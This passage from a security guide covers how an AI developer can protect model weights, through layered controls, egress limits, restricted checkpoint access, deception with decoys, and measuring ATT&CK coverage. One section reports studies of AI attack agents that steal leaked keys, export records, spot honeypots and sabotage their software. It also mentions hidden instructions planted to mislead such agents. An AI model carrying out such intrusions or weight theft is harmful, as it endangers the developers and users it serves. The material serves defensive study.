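Eight unreliable controls would therefore stop about 94% of attempts. But an attacker who makes 12 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.942¹² ≈ 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Hutchins and colleagues would answer that defenders learn something from every attempt, but defenders can only learn from attempts they notice.

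Now suppose one stolen administrator account defeats five of the controls at once. Only three remain:

0.7³ ≈ 34%

Controls often fail together in this way because they depend on the same identity provider, administrators or logging system. A second reason is that attackers differ in skill. If half of them have only a 10% chance of being stopped at each step and the other half have a 50% chance, the average is still 30%. But the success rate is now

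(0.9⁸ + 0.5⁸) / 2 ≈ 22%

because the skilled half succeeds 43% of the time. Passing one control is evidence that the attacker can pass the next. Dependence can also help the defender, for example when an alert at step 4 leads the security team to revoke the account the attacker needs at step 7.

RAND tries to make layers of defense independent by design, asking for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The security team should have reason to believe that each layer would hold even if all the others had failed, so two controls that the same administrator can switch off count as one layer. Testers attack each layer separately, and the developer has to treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system.

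The position of a control matters because attackers can skip steps or replace them. If an attacker had to follow the full path, position would make no difference, since making any one control 90% effective instead of 30% would reduce the attacker's success rate from 6% to 0.8%.

| Attacker | All controls at 30% | Step 1 raised to 90% | Step 7 raised to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who follows the example path | 6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
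| Outsider who finds another way in, where the control is still at 30% | 6% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Insider who starts at step 7 | 49% | 49% | 7% |
| Outsider whose stolen administrator account defeats steps 3 to 7 | 34% | 5% | 34% |

The second and third rows support the assume-breach argument. The last row shows its weakness: a strong control on the checkpoint does not stop an account that can change the checkpoint's permissions. If the same account could defeat the controls at steps 2 to 6 but could not change those permissions, the strong control at step 7 would reduce the success rate to 5%. The developer should therefore separate control over checkpoint access from general administration before it spends much on late defenses.

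### Limiting who and what can read the checkpoint

For step 7 (T1530), the developer has already decided to remove checkpoint access from machine roles and to require two people to approve new grants. At SL3, RAND would go further and deny even authorized staff direct read access, because anyone who can read the file can copy it. RAND offers three alternatives to direct access.

The first is a service that accepts only certain requests, such as text in and text out, and that the security team has checked for ways to extract the weights. This check is difficult because a function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless, but someone could call it until they had all of them. The second lets researchers run any code they like on a server that limits its total output, for example to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. The third is a room of computers with no outside connections,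 which nobody may enter or leave with a storage device.

Fewer interfaces mean fewer places to check, but some researchers would lose tools they rely on. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights. Some of its experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

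The developer has already rejected ordinary storage encryption as a control on this step. Encryption becomes more useful if a separate service holds the key and releases it only to approved programs.

Confidential computing can apply the same idea if the protected hardware generates the key and never releases it. Only signed code that the developer has audited can run there, and it returns the model's answers but never the weights. An attacker who steals an identity then gets no readable copy of the weights, provided that no unprotected copy exists elsewhere. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step. In mid-2024, though, RAND judged that confidential computing on GPUs was not yet ready for production, and the versions then available did not protect against physical attacks. A developer should check what its current hardware offers.

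### Moving the checkpoint out

In step 8 (T1537), the attacker has to move 2 TB, which is 16 trillion bits. The time this takes is

time = size in bits / transfer rate

An egress limit caps this rate, which turns the size of the weights against the thief.

| Maximum rate | Full checkpoint, 2 TB | Reduced copy, 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
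| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 44 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 18.5 days |

An attacker transferring data at 1 Gbit/s could start after the security team goes home and finish before midnight, whereas at 10 Mbit/s the team would have more than two weeks to notice.

The last column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND observes that models still perform decently with each weight shortened to 4 bits, and that part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It recommends assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression could shorten a theft from months to days, although the full tests covered only two small models. Likewise, if a future model with the same abilities takes up a tenth of the space, the developer needs a limit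 ten times lower for the same protection.

Attackers can avoid alerts by transferring data slowly. An alert set at 100 Mbit/s won't be triggered by a copy that leaves at 5 Mbit/s over five weeks. A hard cap on the total data transferred still works because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the transfer. The cap must cover all accounts together. RAND suggests, as one example, giving up to 50 researchers a monthly output quota of 1 GB each. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could remove the reduced copy in four months.

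A cap on the developer's own network connection may not slow a copy between accounts at the same cloud provider, so the developer still needs its rule against unlisted accounts for that route.

### How low a limit can go

A limit on outbound data must leave enough capacity for legitimate traffic. For SL4, RAND proposes that hardware limit all output from the protected network to about 5% of the weights' size per year. For the example developer this is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kbit/s. At that rate a thief would need 20 years to extract the full checkpoint and two years to extract the reduced copy. But if 100,000 customers each receive 30 KB of text a day (invented figures), the service sends out about 1.1 TB a year, 11 times the limit. Images and video would require far more.

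Compressing the answers could close this gap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more concisely and then encoded them using a language model, which reduced them to about 3% of their original size. For the example developer, 1.1 TB a year would become about 33 GB, which fits under the limit. A server outside the protected network could restore the text before sending it to customers. Customers would receive rewritten answers, though. Rinberg and colleagues found that selecting answers for compressibility did not reduce their quality, but they checked this on only one coding and one math benchmark. Their most extreme method sends ten yes-or-no answers from a large model to a small one. It recovered only 7 to 38% of the difference in ability between the two models on harder benchmarks, so it couldn't replace ordinary service.

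An attacker might also hide stolen data in traffic that looks legitimate. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining egress limits with a rule that every message leaving a model server must answer a request from outside. The attacker then needs accounts to send those requests, which gives investigators something to trace.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" egress limits, which cap the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic called the control experimental and gave no rates. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even after otherwise compromising its systems significantly. More immediately, setting limits forced the company to find out how data left its systems, which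 improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also saw the limits as preparation for a possible move to networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic included criminal groups and ordinary insiders in the scope of these measures. It excluded state programs that specifically target the company, as well as insiders who already have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. This description dates from May 2025, when Anthropic said it might change the measures.

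Experts consulted by RAND disagreed about how useful egress limits are. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. They may have disagreed partly because they had different services in mind, since a video service has to send far more data than a text service.

### Attacks that late controls miss

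Egress limits and narrow interfaces make it harder to steal something large, but a saboteur can do the damage inside the cluster by corrupting training data or altering a checkpoint. RAND's study doesn't cover the integrity of models. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, argues that sabotage becomes more tempting when rival countries are close to each other in AI, because each then gains more from delaying the other than from copying its model. Whether or not this forecast is right, a developer defending against sabotage needs to control who can change data, code and weights, and to compare them regularly with a trusted copy.

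Ideas, like the documents Ding took, are too small for an egress limit to stop. Thiergart notes that a valuable algorithmic secret may consist of a few lines of code. A 3 KB page of notes passes through the 25 kbit/s limit in about one second, and an engineer can remember a model's architecture without copying anything. Once someone has read the idea, no control can take it back. Protection has to come earlier, by restricting access to documents, code and chat channels and securing the laptops and accounts that can open them.

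An attacker may also use the model without stealing it. Someone with a stolen employee account could query an unreleased model, perhaps one without the safeguards applied to customers, and take only the answers. This traffic looks like normal use, so the egress limit would not stop it. More useful controls are strong sign-in, per-account request limits, and monitoring of internal use to the same standard as customer use.

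### Dividing the effort

The choice should start with the attacker's objective. If the attacker has to move something large out, most of the effort belongs at the last two steps. If little or nothing has to leave, most of it belongs at the steps before the attacker reaches the data or the model. Placement also depends on the attacker's class. Criminal groups reuse their methods against many companies, so early defenses based on past attacks stop more of them. Insiders start past the early defenses, and state institutions are more likely to have a way through them that defenders don't know about.

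| Objective | Criminal groups (OC3) | Insiders (OC3) | State institutions (OC4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the checkpoint | Split between entry and the last two steps | Almost all at the last two steps | Mostly the last two steps, in independent layers |
| Learn research methods | Laptops, accounts and phishing | Who can open which documents | Both, with fewer people knowing the whole method |
| Sabotage a model | Packages and the build system | Second review of changes | Both, plus comparison with trusted copies |
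| Use the model in place | Sign-in and account recovery | Request limits and monitoring | Both, plus separate access for unreleased models |

To protect its checkpoint, the example developer might put 60% of its effort into steps 7 and 8, 25% into steps 1 to 3, and the rest into the cluster. These percentages are invented. Even if its late controls are excellent, it shouldn't stop spending effort on steps 1 to 3, because an attacker can also use laptops and accounts to reach its research methods, its training data and the systems that enforce the late controls.

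## Adding countermeasures and deception with D3FEND and Engage

The courses-of-action matrix shows where a response is missing, but not which countermeasures could fill the gap. Two other MITRE catalogs can help. D3FEND describes technical countermeasures and how they work. Engage covers planned deception, including decoys like the false credentials and false checkpoint in the matrix.

### How D3FEND links an attack to a defense

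In the SP 800-53 mapping, an analyst links each control to a technique by hand. D3FEND links countermeasures to techniques through the object that the attacker and the defender both act on. Kaloroumakis and Smith, in *Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures*, call this object a digital artifact, which can be a file, a running process or anything else that exists inside a computer or network.

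One entry in D3FEND might record that a technique accesses a certain kind of file, and another that a countermeasure analyzes such files. Software can then infer that the countermeasure may be relevant to the technique, although nobody has linked the two directly. D3FEND also arranges artifacts such as files in a hierarchy. A Linux service's configuration file is a type of configuration file, which is a type of file, so a defender can search for countermeasures at any of these levels.

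MITRE built the first version of D3FEND mainly from more than 500 cybersecurity patents, because patents explain how a product works in more detail than marketing material does. But companies never use about 40% of US patented inventions, and D3FEND includes methods whether or not anyone uses them, so an entry is not evidence that a working product exists.

The original paper named five defensive tactics. ServiceNow's *MITRE D3FEND framework* lists seven, adding Model and Restore. The table applies the tactics to step 2 of the example path, in which malware finds cloud credentials in a file on a researcher's laptop (T1552.001). The attacker touches two objects here, the file and the credential inside it. The examples are informal, so the developer should compare them with D3FEND's own entry for the technique.

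| Tactic | Purpose | Example for step 2 | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Understand the system | List the laptops and repositories that hold credential files | File |
| Harden | Reduce weaknesses in advance | Issue short-lived credentials bound to the laptop | Credential |
| Detect | Identify malicious activity | Alert when a new package reads the file | File |
| Isolate | Contain the attacker | Run packages where they can't read the home folder | File |
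| Deceive | Lead the attacker to something the defender watches | Put a false credential where malware will look | Both |
| Evict | Remove the attacker | Revoke the credential | Credential |
| Restore | Return the system to a better state | Rebuild the laptop and issue a new credential | Both |

D3FEND adds the last column to a list of controls. Alerts and isolation on the laptop can't stop an attacker who has already copied the file, but revoking the credential can. A developer with five defenses for the file and none for the credential might think step 2 was well covered, but an attacker who copied the file once would defeat all five.

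Thinking about objects also helps buyers ask vendors better questions. Kaloroumakis and Smith give the example of products that check whether a running program's code has changed in memory. A buyer should ask when the product checks the code, what it compares the code with, and whether that reference is on the machine under attack. MITRE's diagram tool, *D3FEND CAD*, lets a team draw the attack, the artifact and the countermeasure together.

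D3FEND doesn't show what a countermeasure costs or how often it works. A link between an attack technique and a countermeasure may mean only that both involve the same digital artifact. D3FEND also excludes measures that don't directly involve such artifacts. Kaloroumakis and Smith put a password policy in scope but staff security training out of scope. A colleague's judgment about whether a request for checkpoint access makes sense would have no obvious place either.

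The catalog can also lag behind ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* (2026), D3FEND adopted ATT&CK 19.0 in July 2026, and the log lists no later update through September. Techniques added in version 20 in October may therefore have no countermeasures in D3FEND yet.

### How Engage organizes deception

MITRE's *A Practical Guide to Adversary Engagement* (2022) uses denial and deception, two of the responses in the matrix, in a broader sense. Denial includes impairing the attacker as well as stopping them, and deception includes hiding things as well as showing false ones. Taking away a machine role's permission to read the checkpoint is denial, while letting that role find a false checkpoint is deception. Engage combines the two under three goals:

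- Expose: reveal that an attacker is present. Searching logs for suspicious activity is ordinary security work, but planting a false credential and searching the logs for its use is engagement.
- Affect: raise the attacker's costs or reduce the value of what they take, for instance by slowing connections or leaving contradictory documents for them to find.
- Elicit: let the attacker operate in a controlled environment to learn their methods.

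Two further goals, Prepare and Understand, come before and after these three. In Prepare, the defender sets a measurable objective, gets agreement from management and lawyers, and decides what risk is acceptable and when to stop the operation. In Understand, the defender turns the records into intelligence and uses it to change the next operation. For example, the defender might move a decoy that an attacker ignored.

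Engage also links its activities to ATT&CK through the weaknesses that attackers expose when they use each technique. For instance, an attacker who collects credentials from files usually has to try them to find out what they give access to.

Eliciting can produce a lot of information. MITRE reports that nine of its own operations yielded an average of 40 new pieces of intelligence each, compared with about two indicators before it engaged the attacker. The figure is not independent, since MITRE promotes the method. Eliciting also means allowing an intruder to continue, which is a bad idea near model weights. MITRE recommends a separate environment for encouraging an attacker without risking real assets. The example developer has no team to run one, so it concentrates on exposing intruders.

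### Three decoys for the example developer

The developer plans a false checkpoint, a false credential and an unused storage bucket. The technique identifiers in the table are the closest matches.

| Decoy | What triggers it | Innocent triggers | What the alert starts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False 2 TB checkpoint | Reading any part of it (T1530) | A backup job; a script that evaluates every checkpoint it finds | Suspend the identity, block copies out of checkpoint storage, call an analyst | The attacker knows the real file's name, or notices that no training run produced this one |
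| False cloud credential in a research repository | The attacker finds it (T1552.001), but the alert comes when they use it (T1078.004) | A researcher reusing an old script; a scanner that tests leaked credentials; a coding agent | Suspend the account or machine that used it; replace the real credentials in that repository | The attacker copies it but never tries it, or suspects it because the real credentials nearby are short-lived |
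| Unused bucket with a plausible project name | Listing its contents (T1619 Cloud Storage Object Discovery) | Inventory and cost tools; an administrator cleaning up | Identify who listed it; suspend the identity if it also set off another alert | Nothing ever reads or writes there; an exception for the inventory tool hides an attacker who steals that tool's identity |

The false checkpoint works best if only machine roles can read it. The developer has already removed those roles' access to the real checkpoint, so an attacker who collects a node's credentials in step 6 would find only the false one. Training jobs have their own identities, so they have no reason to read the file with a machine role. The file can contain random numbers in the right format. An attacker who loads it will soon see that the model produces nonsense, but the first read will already have triggered the alert.

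The false credential should grant no access. Each repository needs a different one because an attacker may try the credential from an outside machine, and defenders can then tell from the alert which repository it came from only if it is unique.

Decoys should produce far fewer alerts than the behavioral detector that flagged about 72 innocent employees' actions a year. Suppose innocent activity sets off the three decoys twice a year, an intruder gets in once every ten years, and half of such intruders touch a decoy (all invented figures). The share of alerts that are real is

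0.05 / (0.05 + 2) ≈ 2.4%

So nearly all the alerts would still be false, even though MITRE describes decoy alerts as high-fidelity. But an analyst can investigate two alerts a year thoroughly. The first response to an alert should be easy to reverse, such as suspending a session for 15 minutes while someone calls its owner.

### Experiments with human attackers

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a pilot in which one three-person red team attacked a working research network four times. The first time, the team didn't know about the decoys. It aimed 83% of its exploits at them, although they made up 19% of the machines, and blamed its own typing or tools when the exploits failed. Later, the researchers warned the team about decoys when the network had none, and the team confidently identified some real machines as decoys.

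The pilot had no control group, and the same people took part each time. *The Tularosa Study* (2019) describes a much larger experiment with more than 130 professional red-teamers. Each worked alone on an identical copy of a network with 50 real machines. For some participants, the researchers added 50 decoys that answered scans like real machines but could not be exploited. Some participants also read a warning that there might be deception on the network.

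In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed results from 123 participants. The last column counts alerts for attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, against real machines.

| Group | Participants | Successful exploits reported (mean) | EternalBlue alerts (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
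| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants who faced decoys sent about 25% less data to real machines. Screen recordings showed six of them downloading valuable system files, compared with 13 participants without decoys, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before exploiting a real machine, which is the most useful result for a defender who wants to expose intruders.

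The warning didn't weaken the decoys. Participants who received it set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who didn't. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. One participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

These results probably overstate what the example developer can expect. Participants had little time, faced no live defenders and suffered no consequences for conspicuous activity. The decoys doubled the number of machines, so part of the delay came from having more to scan. The experiment also tested false machines on an office-style network rather than false files and credentials in a cloud account. A second experiment, the Moonraker Study, tested deception on the machines themselves and also found that fewer participants completed their task.

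Detailed knowledge of the decoys helped attackers more than a general warning did. In the last phase of the pilot, the red team read the decoy system's user guide and then avoided detection, though only by using slower, older methods.

### Experiments with AI attackers

Groups such as GTG-1002 already let AI agents run most of an intrusion, so decoys have to deceive AI agents as well as people. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested small language models against a mock service that leaked a real key. In two exploratory sessions, a model ignored the decoys placed beside the leak, took the real key and exported the protected records within six requests.

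Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another model under three conditions. The model exported the records in all 20 sessions in which the leak remained. It failed in all 20 in which Ghifiardi had closed the leak, and in all 20 in which he had replaced the leaked key with a false one. The false key was therefore no better than closing the leak at preventing the export, but it let the defense identify the attacker and cut off its access in 19 of 20 sessions.

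This supports putting the false checkpoint where an attacker would otherwise have found the real one. It also suggests that decoys do not replace fixing permissions. The evidence is limited to one artificial service and two small models, and in the 60 sessions the instructions specified where the model should look. More capable models may behave differently.

In a separate test, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the false one it found and lost its access. At the example developer, a researcher's coding agent could do the same with the false credential. Logs that distinguish an agent's actions from its user's would help analysts recognize such cases.

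*Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an AI attack agent called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots (decoy systems built to attract attackers) in 97% of cases when its prompt contained specific clues, and in 19% without them. In *Rouxii* (2026), the study of that agent, the researchers gave the agent ways to exploit flaws in the honeypot software, and it sabotaged the software 67% of the time. The example developer's decoys are inert files and a powerless credential, which offer less to attack than a honeypot running its own software.

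*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognized. It proposes a defense that sends all further requests from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application, so that even a working exploit doesn't reach the original.

### Upkeep, staff trust and attackers who expect decoys

Decoys need regular maintenance, and MITRE warns that a company can't install deception and forget about it. When the developer renames its models or moves to a new storage system, the false checkpoint has to change too, or it will look abandoned. Someone also has to set off each decoy from time to time to check that the alert still arrives. An organization that can't answer its existing alerts would gain little from the additional ones that decoys produce.

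Decoys may make staff feel that the company is trying to trap them. MITRE suggests that a conversation is enough when a curious employee opens one. The developer could tell everyone that decoys exist without saying where they are. The Tularosa results suggest that announcing decoys wouldn't make them less effective against outsiders, but the results don't show how it would affect insiders, who know what real projects look like. MITRE says deception aimed at insiders needs to be much more realistic. The few people who know where the decoys are can avoid them, so none of those people should be able to read the weights.

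Decoys can also mislead honest researchers. Someone might load the false checkpoint and spend a day investigating why the model failed. MITRE's example of a decoy is a folder of fake research results, which seems especially risky at a company where colleagues and their AI agents build on each other's findings. The example developer should use decoys that nobody could mistake for evidence about how to train a model.

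The legal risk depends on what a decoy does. MITRE limits its activities to the defender's own network, and a decoy file that sits in storage and raises an alert stays within that limit. Some defenses go further by hiding instructions in text that an attacker's AI agent will read. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes one that makes the agent follow false leads and waste its budget. *Say Shibboleth* warns that some such defenses could count as hacking back, and that AI developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. The example developer should leave out hidden instructions because its own coding agents would read them too.

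A careful attacker who expects decoys may try fewer credentials and open fewer files. That slows the theft but also triggers fewer alerts, so a long period without decoy alerts isn't evidence that nobody is inside. An attacker who was in the network before the decoys were added may recognize them as new. The developer should therefore fix the checkpoint's permissions before adding the three decoys, and shouldn't relax any other control because of them.

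## Measuring coverage and finding the gaps

The example developer now has controls, owners and tests, and its managers will want to know how much of the attack these cover. Security teams use "coverage" to mean that a detection rule exists in a database, that it receives the right logs, or that it raised an alert last month. The developer should decide which of these counts as a defense before it calculates a coverage score.

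### Keeping a record for each technique

The developer can build the score from a record with one row per technique:

1. Fix the list of techniques. Note the ATT&CK version and the reason for each exclusion, so that nobody can raise the score by quietly dropping a difficult technique.
2. Record the data. Note which logs would contain traces of the technique, and whether the security team receives them.
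3. Record the analytic that searches those logs, including its exceptions.
4. Record the preventive control separately.
5. Record the last test, with its date, the action the testers tried and the result.
6. Rank what is missing by the importance of the technique.

A technique that can occur in several systems needs a row for each system. For example, attackers can use Credentials in Files (T1552.001) on laptops and in the code host, and a rule for one doesn't cover the other.

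ATT&CK's detection strategies are a good starting point for the second and third steps. According to MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX*, each strategy belongs to one technique and typically refers to one to three analytics. An analytic lists the data components it needs and the log sources that supply them, such as system call records from auditd, the Linux audit service. The developer can compare these log sources with the logs it collects.

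A published detection strategy provides no coverage until someone collects the logs and deploys a rule. Version 20 has 703 detection strategies for 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so almost every technique has one, whether or not the developer can detect it. This includes access to the cloud metadata service, which is step 6 of the example path.

Teams often present the results in ATT&CK Navigator, a free MITRE tool that displays the matrix. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025), a survey of research, lists it among the tools for visualizing and analyzing attacks. A Navigator layer is a file that can give each technique a score, a color and a comment. Navigator can combine layers with a formula, for instance to multiply a technique's importance by its lack of coverage. A layer doesn't separate a technique's entries by system, so the developer needs a different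 layer for each system, such as laptops or the cluster. The security training organization SANS describes another option, DeTT&CT, an open-source Python program for measuring coverage against ATT&CK.

### Three scores for the same eight steps

The table shows the developer's record for the example path before it adds its decoys. All entries are invented.

| Step | Data collected | Tagged rule | Preventive control | Last detection test |
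|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. T1195.001 Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools | Package installs on laptops | None | Package mirror with a three-day wait | Not run |
| 2. T1552.001 Credentials in Files | File access on Macs | Yes, but for Windows logs | Short-lived credentials | No alert |
| 3. T1078.004 Cloud Accounts | Sign-in log | Yes, running | Sign-in only from company devices | Alert |
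| 4. T1613 Container and Resource Discovery | None; the cluster's audit log is off | Yes, but with no log to search | Access only to a project's own namespace | No alert |
| 5. T1611 Escape to Host | Processes on GPU nodes | Yes, running | Admission policy | Alert |
| 6. T1552.005 Cloud Instance Metadata API | Only later use of the credentials | None | No storage permissions for machine roles | Not run |
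| 7. T1530 Data from Cloud Storage | Every checkpoint read or attempt | Yes, running | Two people approve new permissions | No alert |
| 8. T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account | Copies between accounts | Yes, running | Block on copies to unlisted accounts | No alert |

Coverage of the eight techniques depends on how it is defined. Six have a rule tagged with their identifier (75%), four have a rule that works on logs from the place where the step occurs (50%), and only two produced an alert in a test (25%). A developer that reports "75% coverage" without giving the definition may therefore have a network in which most of the attack goes unnoticed.

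The two rules that ran but failed had faults that are easy to miss when reading the rules. The rule for step 7 ignores machine roles because training jobs once used them to read checkpoints. The rule for step 8 flags large transfers, but the testers sent a small file.

These percentages treat every technique as equally important. To correct for this, the developer can weight each technique by its choke point score from the earlier ranking:

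weighted coverage = choke point scores of covered techniques / choke point scores of all techniques

The eight scores add up to 44.

| Test of coverage | Simple coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A rule has the technique's tag | 6/8 = 75% | 35/44 ≈ 80% |
| The rule runs where the step occurs | 4/8 = 50% | 29/44 ≈ 66% |
| The rule produced an alert in a test | 2/8 = 25% | 12/44 ≈ 27% |

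Weighting is most useful for deciding which gap to close first. A working alert for any of the six remaining techniques would raise simple coverage from 25% to 37.5%. Weighted coverage would rise to 50% with an alert for Data from Cloud Storage (T1530), 43% with one for Transfer Data to Cloud Account (T1537), and 32% with one for Container and Resource Discovery (T1613).

The developer should therefore start with T1530, where it only has to remove an exception from a rule. Machine roles already can't read the checkpoint, but the security team still needs the alert, because an unexplained attempt with a node's credentials suggests that someone has taken over the node. A developer that ranked its gaps by prevalence would start with T1552.001 instead, which may be reasonable if it worries mainly about criminals.

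An average can also hide a complete lack of tested coverage against one kind of attacker. For example, an insider who starts at step 7 has to get past only the last two alerts, and neither works.

### What a colored matrix leaves out

If a layer colored every technique with a tagged detection rule green, six of the eight cells would be green. Coloring techniques with preventive controls as well would turn all eight green. Separate layers for detection and prevention are better because the two fail in different ways. An attacker can keep trying to get past a block that nobody monitors, while an alert may arrive after the attacker has stolen the checkpoint.

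A green cell also doesn't show how many ways there are to carry out the technique. Sundar reported that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) treated the meaning of "coverage" as a research question in its plans for 2026. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes the center's answer, which is to count a technique's implementations, meaning the behaviorally distinct ways of executing it. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task in Windows through PowerShell, through a command-line program or by editing the Registry. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8.

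The center's Detection Coverage Calculator automates this count for rules written in Sigma, a common format for detection rules. It also scores each rule's precision (how well it separates attacks from ordinary activity) and how hard the rule is to evade.

The calculator would be of limited use to the example developer. Its detailed log mappings are for Windows Security events and Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool, but the example path runs through Macs, a Kubernetes cluster and cloud storage. Its catalog of implementations comes from ATT&CK's examples and from Atomic Red Team, a library of small attack tests, so a method missing from both won't count as a gap. The center used a language model to turn this material into structured entries, and Feffer gives no error rate for that step.

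The developer can still apply the idea by hand to its most important techniques. For T1530, it might list a person using the storage service's web page, a script using its programming interface, and a training job that reads the bucket like a local folder. It would then test the alert against each.

### What studies of security products found

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known independent measurement of coverage, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It examined detection rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and from the public Sigma collection, as they stood in October 2022. It compared the rules' tags with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK, leaving out sub-techniques.

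Carbon Black's rules covered 55% of the techniques, Splunk's 52% and Elastic's 48%. The rules that Splunk and Elastic rated as high risk or above covered only 25% and 26%, respectively. Carbon Black had no risk score. Sigma's rules covered 79%, but this also fell without the less critical rules.

None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. To find out why, three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and agreed on likely reasons for 51. The most common reason, given for 21 techniques, was that the suggested detection methods were ineffective, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Another 13 techniques targeted infrastructure such as cloud servers rather than the computers these products monitor. Nine depended on which applications the customer ran, including Steal Application Access Token (T1528), which resembles what the agents did at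 Hugging Face. A low score can therefore mean that a vendor left out rules that would have been ineffective. An AI developer also can't expect a standard product to monitor all the cloud steps on its list.

Virkud and colleagues also compared how the vendors tagged rules for the same threats. They found 37 threats, including malware, software flaws and attacker groups, for which at least two products had specific rules. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique tag, and the tags matched completely for only one threat. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic tagged its rule as command and control while Splunk tagged its rule as exfiltration. An analyst could reach a different conclusion about the attacker's goal depending on which product the company had bought.

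Some MITRE staff were not worried when the researchers showed them these results. One argued that the variety of labels could even be a good thing. That is reasonable if the labels help experienced analysts explain an alert, but the variety is a problem for a score that counts labels. A cyber risk company told the researchers that some of its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) found that security products' visibility of the same technique varied greatly between rounds of MITRE's public tests, probably because the rounds used different procedures. It concluded that a technique is too coarse a unit for measuring coverage and recommended counting implementations, as the center now does.

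Newer evidence is scarce. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) states that existing rules cover only a fraction of ATT&CK techniques, but it cites other work for this instead of measuring it. The center presents its case study of 144 Sigma analytics for Windows Security logs as further evidence that ATT&CK tags don't show a rule's depth or quality.

Vendors publish coverage figures too. Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising. A developer can use such figures to help choose which techniques to check, but should confirm them on its own systems before relying on them.

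### When the score changes but the defense does not

A new version of ATT&CK can immediately change a coverage score. In April 2026, version 19 split the Defense Evasion tactic and reorganized Impair Defenses (T1562). Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that the update merged T1562 and two of its sub-techniques into a single technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and gave the other sub-techniques new identifiers. A developer that had counted the three merged entries as covered now counts one.

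Elastic automatically updates the tags on its prebuilt rules, but customers have to remap their custom rules by hand. They have to decide whether each rule under the old tactic now belongs under Stealth, Defense Impairment or another tactic.

Rules with deprecated tags don't appear on Elastic's coverage grid. Suppose, using invented figures, that the example developer covers 95 of its 190 techniques, and that ten of those each depend on a single custom rule with a deprecated tag. Coverage on the grid would fall from 50% to about 45%, even though every rule still works.

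Old alerts cause a different error. Each alert keeps the tag its rule had when it fired, and MITRE reused TA0005, formerly the identifier for Defense Evasion, for Stealth. A chart of TA0005 alerts over 2026 could therefore combine Defense Evasion alerts from the spring with Stealth alerts from the autumn. The count might fall only because alerts about disabled security tools now appear under TA0112 (Defense Impairment).

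The list of techniques also grows. Enterprise ATT&CK had 691 techniques and sub-techniques in version 18 and 706 in version 20, so a developer that covered 345 of them throughout would see its score fall from 49.9% to 48.9%. Developers also need to convert any records organized by ATT&CK's data sources, which MITRE deprecated in version 18 and is no longer adding to.

At each ATT&CK update, the developer should score the same set of rules against both the old and new technique lists. Any difference between the two scores comes from changes to ATT&CK. Linking test results to rules rather than to technique identifiers also helps, because changing a rule's tag doesn't make the rule less effective.

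### Rating the whole program with M3TID and INFORM

Managers may also want to know how well the whole security program uses what it learns about attackers. MITRE (2024) released M3TID ("measure, maximize and mature threat-informed defense") for this purpose. It divided a program into three dimensions: threat intelligence, defensive measures, and testing and evaluation. According to MITRE CTID's *Measuring Threat-Informed Defense*, each dimension's score was the average of its five component scores, which could be up to six points each.

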